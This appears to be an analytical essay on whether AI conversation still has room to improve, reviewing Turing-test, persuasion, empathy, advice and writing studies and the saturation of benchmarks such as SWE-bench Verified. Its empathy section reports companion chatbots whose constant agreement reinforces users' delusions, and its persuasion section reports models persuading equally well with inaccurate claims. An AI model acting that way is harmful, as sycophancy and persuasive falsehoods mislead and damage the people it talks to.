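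To separate them, Zhao and colleagues used eight short stories about situations such as deception, irony or misunderstanding, each ending with a question about what a character was thinking or doing. People, GPT-4 and later GPT-5 answered the questions in writing. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't find the machine by looking for mistakes. They then paired human answers with AI answers, making 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. More than 3,800 people judged one pair each. Half had to find the AI's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, each for the pairs with its own answers.

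The researchers measured the judges' ability with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one response. The hit rate H is how often a judge says "first" when the answer they are looking for does come first. The false-alarm rate F is how often they say "first" when it comes second. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who says "first" 80% of the time without reading has H = F = 0.8 and a d′ of zero. Someone who is right 75% of the time in either order has H = 0.75 and F = 0.25, which gives 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35. At 55% right, d′ is only 0.25. A negative value means that the judge sees a difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

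| Judge and material | d′ when looking for the AI's answer | d′ when looking for the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4 pairs | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People, GPT-5 pairs | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 pairs | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 pairs | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People were right roughly three times in four against GPT-4, but barely better than chance against GPT-5 when they had to find the human's answer. GPT-5 was a far better judge of the same pairs, and its score may understate its ability because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair, from four judgments in each order, and adjusted perfect results downwards, which capped it at about 2.6.

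To measure how much evidence of their source the answers contained, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features of the text, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers contained less of this evidence, but most of it remained, so the people who failed to spot GPT-5 were mainly missing evidence that was in the text.

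GPT-4's answers were recognisable because they were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were no longer distinctive in length, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many judges missed this change and still treated length as a sign of AI. People who often used chatbots paid more attention to punctuation and typing errors, and they did better when they had to find the AI's answer.

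The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human judges. The classifier learned from pairs with known sources, while each person judged a single pair without feedback. The task was also very unlike conversation, since the judges read short finished answers and could not ask questions. The researchers did not instruct the models to imitate people, so the 92.5% applies to GPT-5's normal style. A prompt that asked for typing errors and sparse punctuation might have hidden much of the difference from human writing.

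*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI detection on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The human judges were right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text from statistical patterns, identified the human conversation in 89%. GPTZero was about as accurate when the models had the persona as when they didn't, while the human judges' accuracy fell from 69% without the persona to 40% with it. GPTZero could therefore still tell GPT-4.5 and LLaMa from humans in live chat when the models were deliberately trying to seem human, but the paper did not test GPT-5's conversations.

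It is much harder to show that a text carries no trace of machine authorship than to show that it carries one. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) treats classifier accuracy close to 50% as a sign of successful imitation, but such a score may only mean that the classifier is poor. On the same conversations where GPTZero reached 89%, which proves there was a trace to find, a classifier that only counted words scored 47%, and an older detector called DetectGPT scored 46%.

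Machines aren't always better judges than people. GPTZero recognised ELIZA as a machine in only 59% of cases, though two recent language models did so every time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45%.

### Human-likeness as a bounded target

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's replies and people's replies cannot fall below zero, the value it would have if the model imitated people perfectly. A score for human-likeness therefore has a ceiling by definition. A model that reaches this ceiling can still change, but any change in how it replies will make it less like people.

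The test in which GPT-4.5 scored 73% measured what judges expected of a person, so that score is not an exception. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human participants might have done just as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Answer quality doesn't have the same limit. Most people would tell the programmer whose online shop loses orders that they have no idea why. A model that finds the fault gives a much better but much less typical answer, so it would be more likely to pass a Turing test if it withheld that answer. Without a persona, GPT-4o had no higher a win rate than ELIZA, even though ELIZA only matches keywords and cannot look for a fault in a program.

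Comparing the model with experts instead of ordinary people would make the test more demanding, but the target would still be limited by what experts can do. If an experienced programmer needs a day to find a fault, a model that perfectly imitated that programmer would also take a day. If it found the fault in a minute, the judge would know that it was a machine, even though the faster answer would be better.

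Passing a Turing test shows that a model can be mistaken for a person in one kind of conversation, with a particular prompt and particular judges. It is therefore no evidence that models have stopped improving at conversation. To find out whether models explain, advise or persuade better than people, researchers have to measure the outcomes of conversations.

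## Where model conversation is better or worse than people's

If a reply only has to be good for the person who receives it, a model's reply can in principle be better than a person's. Whether human conversation is still a limit in practice depends on the skill and on which people the model is compared with.

### The typical human, the best human and the best possible answer

Suppose a tenant asks whether she may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating. A typical friend would guess. An excellent tenancy lawyer would know the rules, ask about her contract and warn her about the risk of eviction. The best possible answer might also take account of a court ruling from last week that the lawyer hasn't read. A model's answer might be better than the friend's, worse than the lawyer's and far short of the best possible one.

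The only ceiling on a quality score is the best possible answer. A competent cook already reaches it when asked how long to boil an egg, but on other questions even the best human falls far short. The same model can therefore be better than people on some questions and worse on others, and the results below compare models with different people.

### Persuasion: ahead of champion debaters

Persuasion is easier to measure than most conversational skills, because researchers can ask people their opinion before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being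 told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. If the control group's final ratings average 50 and those of comparable people who talked to a debater average 58.3, the debater's effect is 8.3 points.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

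| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 Prolific participants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read what it would have written in their place, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. The coaching did not reliably improve their results. The 4.1 points in the last row come from a calculation within a single study, which puts the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching at 6.0 points. None of the 275 people who argued against the models in the first two studies reliably beat the AI's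 average.

The models' lead over the coached debaters came from writing more text, faster than anyone can type. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead disappeared (0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6). At that length and speed, the models were about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Writing more is still a real advantage in a text chat, since a user gets the long reply within seconds.

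In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

Earlier studies had found no such lead. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies available by May 2025, with 17,422 participants. On average, models and people differed by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations. But seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and the models in those seven were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models of 2026 may be more persuasive, or conversation may suit models better than single messages do. The two papers can't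 separate these explanations.

The models in these experiments were more persuasive than both the typical and the best human, so human ability is not a ceiling on models in text-based persuasion. However, the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or a family doctor might do better. Persuasiveness also doesn't show that the conversations were good for participants. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

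### Empathy: high ratings, uncertain benefit

Peter, Riemer and West (2025) wrote in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that recent models in many cases write more persuasively and empathetically than humans. Based on this paper, the University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) described chatbots' communication skills as "now better than most people's".

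The evidence is weaker than the publicity suggested. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, an essay for general readers, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) called their paper a "comprehensive meta-analysis". In its abstract, they called it a perspective, an article that uses existing research to argue for a view. A meta-analysis pools the results of all studies that meet fixed criteria. Hölbling and colleagues did that for persuasion, with research up to the same month, and found a tie. "Most people" is also a modest standard for empathy, since few people are trained to comfort others.

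The donation experiment directly compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers. Participants rated the model as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. They also rated it higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, but Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that a general sense of having been convinced explains part of this. Length seems to matter here too. When the models in the earlier experiment had to write short, slow messages, people's sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points out of 100. A longer reply can respond to more of what someone has said, which may be enough to make them feel listened to.

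People can feel understood without being better off. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion and therapy chatbots, lists experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness, partly because users felt heard. These results don't show whether a friend would have helped more. *Tool or Companion?* describes both short-term relief and emotional dependence, and warns that a chatbot's constant agreement can reinforce delusions. If a lonely person suspects his neighbours are spying on him, he may rate a friend who questions the suspicion as less empathetic than a chatbot that shares his alarm, even though the friend helps him more. Empathy ratings can therefore rise above the human level while the conversation gets worse for the person giving them.

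### Advice: behind the professionals who know the case

The results are quite different for demanding professional advice. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 people with business experience in Europe write 413 questions based on cases from their own work. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. Six models answered every question. For 33 questions, the person who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer. Two other experts then judged each answer without knowing who or what had written it. The judging took more than 4,000 hours.

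The judges marked each answer against the checklist and scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, such as reasoning and clarity. A question counted as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the general qualities. With eight items on the checklist, an answer had to meet at least five.

| Author of the answers | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, 33 questions | Checklist met, 33 questions | General quality, 33 questions |
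|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 |

Arnal and colleagues compare the experts' 92.4% with Fable 5's 56.9%, but these figures come from different sets of questions. On the 33 questions the experts answered, Fable 5 solved 39.4%, so the gap is larger than in their main table.

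Two features of the design widened the gap. Arnal and colleagues kept a question only if a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met on average no more than 60% of its checklist. They rewrote questions or checklists about 30 times before these passed. This selects for requirements that a model is unlikely to think of. The people who wrote the checklists also wrote the human answers, so they knew what the judges would look for.

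One published example shows how much this could matter. The head of a German grocery chain asks for a one-page memo that recommends one of three ways to expand. The checklist requires, among other things, a breakdown of investment for each of the five years and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, neither of which appears in the question. One judge found that a model's memo met only 2 of the 8 items, but gave it 5 out of 5 for both clarity and practical usefulness. The other judge found that it met 1.5 items and gave it 2 out of 5 for both.

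On general quality, Fable 5 was only 0.29 points behind the experts. But judges ranked the expert's answer first out of seven in 74% of cases, without knowing which one was human. They had also marked the checklist, which may have influenced the ranking, but a preference that strong is hard to explain by the checklist alone. EuroExec is good evidence that the tested models fell short of a professional on difficult questions from that professional's own experience. It is much weaker evidence of how they compare with professionals on an average working day, and no evidence of how they compare with typical people, most of whom would do badly on these questions.

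All six models can write a fluent memo, but the best solved three times as many of the 413 questions as the worst, and even the best could have scored much higher. This matters for the claim that chat is saturated, because each item was a single typed question with a typed answer.

### Writing: repetitive, but not clearly worse

Originality is harder to judge than advice, because no checklist can specify what an original text should contain. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) counts only surface signs of what readers call slop, the stiff and repetitive prose they associate with AI. In the study, 18 models did each of 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or writing a cover letter, up to ten times. The score combines excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock phrases.

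The models differed most in how often they repeated their openings. For this, Roongta and colleagues used the formula

score = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N),

where N is the number of texts a model wrote for one task and p is the share of them that start with the model's most common first five words. If seven of ten cover letters start the same way, the score is 100 × (0.7 − 0.1)/0.9, or 67. Mistral Large scored 91, which means that on average about nine in ten of its texts for a task had the same opening. The median model scored 49, or a little over half. Greetings such as "Hi Carol" explain only a small part of this, since Mistral Large still scored 90 without them.

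The repetition in these emails is noticeable only to someone who reads many of them. A recruiter who reads two hundred similar cover letters, for example, may think less of all of them. Originality therefore depends partly on what other people have received, so a tester who looks at one answer at a time will miss the repetition.

SlopBench doesn't show that people do better, because no human writers did the same task ten times. They might have repeated themselves too. For paragraphs and stock phrases, Roongta and colleagues compared the models with old collections of human text, including emails from the energy company Enron and tweets from 2009. The models used between 1.5 and 16.5 dashes per 1,000 words, compared with at most 0.04 in the human collections. But the models used a more varied vocabulary than the human writers in every comparison, which contradicts a common complaint about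 AI prose.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Mistral Large came last no matter how Roongta and colleagues resampled the tasks, but no other model's rank was secure. Visitors to a website also picked the sloppier of two texts, but there were too few votes to show whether readers agreed with the score. SlopBench is decent evidence that models repeat themselves but weak evidence about which model writes best. It remains unclear whether any of them writes better than a typical person or worse than a good author. A developer's newer model can also write worse than its older one, as OpenAI admitted was the case with GPT-5.2.

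### Fit to the reader: about as good as another reader

A good reply concentrates on what matters to the person who asked. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tested whether models can judge this, using 120 web documents in which people had highlighted sentences for their own purposes. These readers used a highlighting service run by the company where Nakayashiki and Watanabe work. Eighteen models ranked each document's sentences by importance, and the top fifth counted as the model's choice.

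Readers and models both tend to pick sentences from certain parts of a document, so some overlap means little. Nakayashiki and Watanabe subtracted it:

excess agreement = (sentences in common − sentences in common expected from position and length) / sentences chosen.

In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chose 14. Two readers shared 4.1 sentences, of which about 3.5 were expected, so their excess agreement was roughly 0.6/14, or 0.04. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7, with 5.9 expected, so their excess agreement was 2.8/14, or 0.20. These two models were unusually similar, but the median for all pairs of models was still 0.09.

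Agreement between models and readers was much lower. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.047, which is not reliably different from the 0.04 between two readers. The best models can therefore guess what a stranger will find important about as well as another stranger can. The median model reached about 0.02. Agreement rose from 0.013 for models from 2024 to 0.037 for those from 2026.

The typical human is not the limit here either, because the sentences that several readers have marked predict what the next reader will mark better than any single reader's choice does. The consensus of six readers reached an excess agreement of 0.056, although this was measured on only 15 documents, and the best model reached 84% of that. A model that picks the same sentences for everybody probably can't do much better, because readers want different things. To improve further, it would need information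 about the particular reader, which is a reason to expect more from the memory features Altman talked about than from a more capable model that has no information about its user.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the models had instructions to rank sentences by importance and the readers had none. The models also kept their top choices, while a reader who had marked too many sentences lost some at random. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe cut the models' choices at random too, the gap between how much the two models agreed with each other and how much the readers did fell by half. Highlighting is also only a small part of conversation. Even so, someone who asks a second chatbot what matters in a contract gets a less independent opinion than they would from a second person.

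### The argument that ordinary requests leave no room

Persuading a sceptic and advising a grocery chain are difficult tasks, and few people use a chatbot for either. If most requests are as simple as the one about the boiled egg, chat could be saturated for most users even though models still fail at executive decisions.

In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) compares progress in language models to progress in aviation. In the 1960s, aircraft had been getting faster for years, and Boeing treated its 747 as a side project to its supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, passenger aircraft still resemble the 747. Supersonic aircraft were too expensive and too loud, and passengers did not value a shorter Atlantic crossing enough to pay for it. Raffel suspects that language models may follow the same pattern, because the cost of training the largest ones rises roughly fivefold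 each year while many uses gain little. For example, someone who wants a taco recipe may not need a model that can settle open mathematical conjectures.

Raffel's comparison with supersonic flight supports a different conclusion from the argument about simple questions. The flight was better for a passenger in a hurry but not worth the price, whereas the taco recipe is supposed to be a case where a better model gives no better answer. If the problem is cost, it can go away, since Raffel himself cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. He takes this as a reason to make good models smaller, but it would also make today's expensive models affordable for ordinary requests. It would not improve an answer that is already the best possible.

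Models may also have more room to improve on simple requests than you can see from a single answer. If one model gets 2% of simple questions wrong and another gets 0.5% wrong, both will almost always give the same correct answer in a single exchange. But someone who asks a hundred questions has a 13% chance of getting only correct answers from the first model (0.98¹⁰⁰) and a 61% chance with the second (0.995¹⁰⁰). This difference hardly matters for recipes, but it does for questions about medicines. The best taco recipe also depends on who is cooking, since a vegetarian with a nut allergy and half an hour to spare needs a different one from a restaurant chef.

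People may also ask for more when models can do more. Someone who trusts a chatbot with a taco recipe might next ask it to plan a week of dinners around a tight budget, two allergies and whatever is in the fridge. The answer could then be wrong in many more ways, and a better model would have room to show it. In the invented example from the start, where 10% of requests were hard and the newer model won 80% of those, its overall win rate was 53%. If users respond to better models by making 30% of their requests hard, the same model wins

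0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.59, or 59%.

Raffel's aviation example suggests that we can't assume people will change their habits when a technology improves, since passengers did not change theirs enough to make supersonic flight profitable. Developers could check whether chatbot users do by comparing what people ask before and after a better model arrives. A test that reuses last year's requests would not detect any change.

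## How benchmarks saturate

Testers can miss progress even if people's requests never change, because no model can score above 100% on a benchmark. As scores approach that ceiling, the differences between models shrink until they are smaller than chance variation. Scores can also plateau well below 100%, either because some questions are faulty or because the test is still too hard for every model.

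### Why steady progress looks like a slowdown

Suppose a model's ability grows by one equal step a year. Exam designers often link ability to the chance of a correct answer with the logistic curve

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The table follows a model that starts at that point, on a test whose questions are all equally difficult.

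| Year | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Error rate | Log-odds | Score if 5% of questions are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 50% | 0 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 27% | 1 | 69.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 2 | 83.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 4.7% | 3 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 1.8% | 4 | 93.3% |
| 5 | 99% | 1 | 0.7% | 5 | 94.4% |

The yearly gain in accuracy falls from 23 points to 1, although ability rises by the same amount each year. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that progress had almost stopped after the third year. The error rate shows the continuing progress more clearly, falling by 46% in the first year and 63% in the last. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, rise by exactly 1 each year. Testers can also avoid the problem by using a scale with no fixed top, such as the length of task a model can complete.

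Log-odds don't help much if the test is short. On 1,000 questions, the model makes about 18 errors in year 4 and 7 in year 5, a difference that chance would rarely produce. On 100 questions, it makes about two errors and then about one, which could easily be luck. The curve is also only an assumption. Real questions vary in difficulty, and equal steps in log-odds may not matter equally to a user.

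The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so a test that is far too hard measures progress as poorly as one that is far too easy. A model five steps below the difficulty of the questions gets 0.7% of them right, and a model four steps below gets 1.8%.

The last column of the table assumes that 5% of the questions have a wrong answer key, so that even a perfect model scores only 95%. The error rate then can't fall below 5%, and in the last year the log-odds of the score rise by 0.19 instead of 1. A tester who knew the ceiling c on the score s could correct for it with

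ln(s / (c − s)),

which restores the equal yearly steps. But the result depends heavily on c when the score is close to it. For the final score of 94.4%, the formula gives 5 if the tester uses the correct ceiling of 95%, but 4.1 with a ceiling of 96% and 2.8 with a ceiling of 100%. There is no way to find the right ceiling except by examining the questions.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

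SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem describes a fault that someone reported in the software. The model tries to fix the fault without seeing the tests that will check its work, and it solves the problem only if every test passes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed the unsuitable ones.

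By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown. The company selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each one, and another team checked any fault they found.

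They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, the task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs use certain annotations in the code. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

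The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so about 82 of the full 500 problems are known to be faulty. If no model can solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score is 418/500, or 83.6%. This ceiling is rough because OpenAI judged the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible" and did not audit the other 362. A lower ceiling still changes how the slowdown looks, since the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% adds 1.25 to the log-odds when measured against 83.6%, compared with 0.35 when measured against 100%.

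That would suggest rapid progress, but some of the models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One had tests that required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning when the software had introduced that setting. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole six-point gain. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so these problems don't explain the gain by themselves, but they make it unreliable.

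To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model remembered, so readers can't subtract the effect from the scores.

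Faulty tests held scores down while memorised answers pushed them up, so a plateau near 81% is a poor measure of programming ability. OpenAI built this benchmark and has competed on it, so the company isn't a neutral judge, but it has stopped reporting its own scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### When the top models can no longer be told apart

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, studied how common plateaus are across 60 benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically tied near the score's ceiling, and stagnated if they are tied well below it.

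A better model can end stagnation, because there are still questions left to answer, but it can't end saturation, because there is almost nothing left to gain. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task. Human performance plays no part in their definition. Several models may all beat people on a test and still score differently enough for the test to distinguish between them.

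To measure how tightly the top models cluster, the researchers take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a test of n questions. They first estimate how much the difference between the two would typically vary by chance:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α).

With α = 1, this is the usual formula for two models that answer separate sets of n questions. With a smaller α, the test counts as if it had fewer questions. Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5, the square root, which makes 1,000 questions count as about 32. They then divide the difference by its chance variation and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

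R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²).

If the five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap between the models grows. The researchers label values of at least 0.9 very high, at least 0.7 high, at least 0.3 moderate, at least 0.01 low, and anything smaller very low.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 1,000 questions. With α = 0.5,

SE = √((0.0736 + 0.0900) / 31.6) = 0.072

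R = 0.02 / 0.072 = 0.28

index = exp(−0.077) = 0.93, or very high.

With α = 1,

SE = √((0.0736 + 0.0900) / 1000) = 0.0128

R = 0.02 / 0.0128 = 1.56

index = exp(−2.44) = 0.09, or low.

The index measures only whether the top models are tied, not how far their scores are from 100%. Akhtar and colleagues avoid assuming a ceiling in advance and use the best observed score as a stand-in, so the best model is always at the ceiling. A high index may therefore indicate stagnation rather than saturation. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation.

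### How much the result depends on one setting

The same two scores count as nearly indistinguishable or as fairly well separated, depending on whether α is 0.5 or 1. Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results change with different settings.

| Change from the standard settings | Correlation between the two rankings of benchmarks | Benchmarks that keep the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
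| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changes, so the index is a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks has the more tightly clustered leaders. The labels are much less stable, and only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep theirs with α = 1. The number of benchmarks labelled saturated therefore depends at least as much on the choice of α as on the benchmarks.

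The researchers say that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label. But their paper gives detailed figures for five benchmarks, and recalculating the index for these with α = 1 produces some large changes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth-best (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
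| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Only LiveBench still looks tightly clustered. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, drops from high to very low.

The choice of α = 0.5 is practical, because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would appear to separate almost any two models. Discounting the number of questions somewhat is also reasonable, since many questions in a benchmark resemble one another and different leaderboards run the same test differently. But the right discount would depend on how similar the questions are, and taking the square root is just a convention.

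The discount is probably too large. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically similar when the gap between their scores is at most 1.96 times its chance variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the gap is 1.23 times the chance variation, so the top models would count as similar. Yet they also say that this benchmark retains strong discriminative power, which is far more plausible given an 11-point gap on 2,500 questions. With no discount (α = 1), the gap is 8.7 times the chance variation.

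The difference is even clearer in the number of questions a test needs. To separate 92% from 90% by the same standard, a tester would need about 1,570 with α = 1 and about 2.5 million with α = 0.5.

Even α = 1 can overstate the role of chance, because the models on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions, and their totals don't show which ones each model got right. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, one model correctly answers every question the other does, plus 20 more. The totals could again be 92% and 90%, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because if the models were equally good, all 20 disagreements would favour the same one only about once in 500,000 times.

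### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size and who had written the questions.

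With the standard settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. Because the index does not account for the ceiling, the 29 include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench as well as saturated ones such as MATH-500, where the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. About half of the benchmarks therefore had tightly clustered leaders, but models had not necessarily mastered them.

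Age and size were the most consistent predictors of the index in a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. The index was higher for older benchmarks and lower for larger ones. The result for size is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of questions, n. Scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.98 with 100 questions, 0.93 with 1,000 and 0.78 with 10,000. Large tests do separate models better, but the formula would have produced some correlation between size and the index even if the top scores had been equally far apart on every benchmark.

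The evidence for an effect of age is weak. The index was 0.7 or higher for 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five. The three age groups averaged 20 benchmarks each, so the difference amounts to two or three benchmarks, and the trend was not statistically significant. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore treats the trend as suggestive rather than as a general rule.

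If the trend is real, one possible cause is that developers repeatedly optimise their models for the same tests. Akhtar and colleagues suspect this, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish it. Older tests may also be easier because their designers had weaker models in mind. Popularity seems to matter less, since a benchmark's citations no longer reliably predicted its index once the researchers took age into account.

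The paper also concludes that keeping the test questions private does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. If half of all benchmarks saturate and privacy makes no difference, all four private ones would still escape saturation 6% of the time by chance (0.5⁴). Even that result would have fallen just short of the usual 5% standard of significance, so the study could hardly have detected any protection. Keeping questions private also makes contamination less likely, even if the top models end up tied. The models that recited repairs from SWE-bench Verified, for example, had learned from public material.

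The comparison between open-ended and multiple-choice benchmarks is fairer, with 31 in the first group and 28 in the second. The two groups were similar in age and had similar index values. A small difference could have gone unnoticed, but simply replacing multiple-choice questions with written answers is unlikely to keep a benchmark useful for much longer.

Benchmarks in several languages seemed more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Those with documented faults had higher saturation values and were about 21 months older. Having experts write the questions was the only design choice that seemed to help. These expert-written benchmarks had lower saturation values than others of comparable age, and several of them, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, were still unsaturated despite long exposure, according to the paper.

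### How stagnation on ARC-AGI-2 ended

ARC-AGI no longer resists saturation. Marcus cited the second of its several versions, ARC-AGI-2, when he argued that GPT-5 was barely an improvement. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some unstated change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the set used for the main leaderboard has 120 puzzles, and at least two people had solved each one.

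In May 2025, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. The other models must have scored between 0% and 3%, so the index was at least 0.71 with the standard settings. That counts as high, although 97% of the test was still unsolved. This was a clear case of stagnation, and the cause lay in the models, since people could solve puzzles that no model could.

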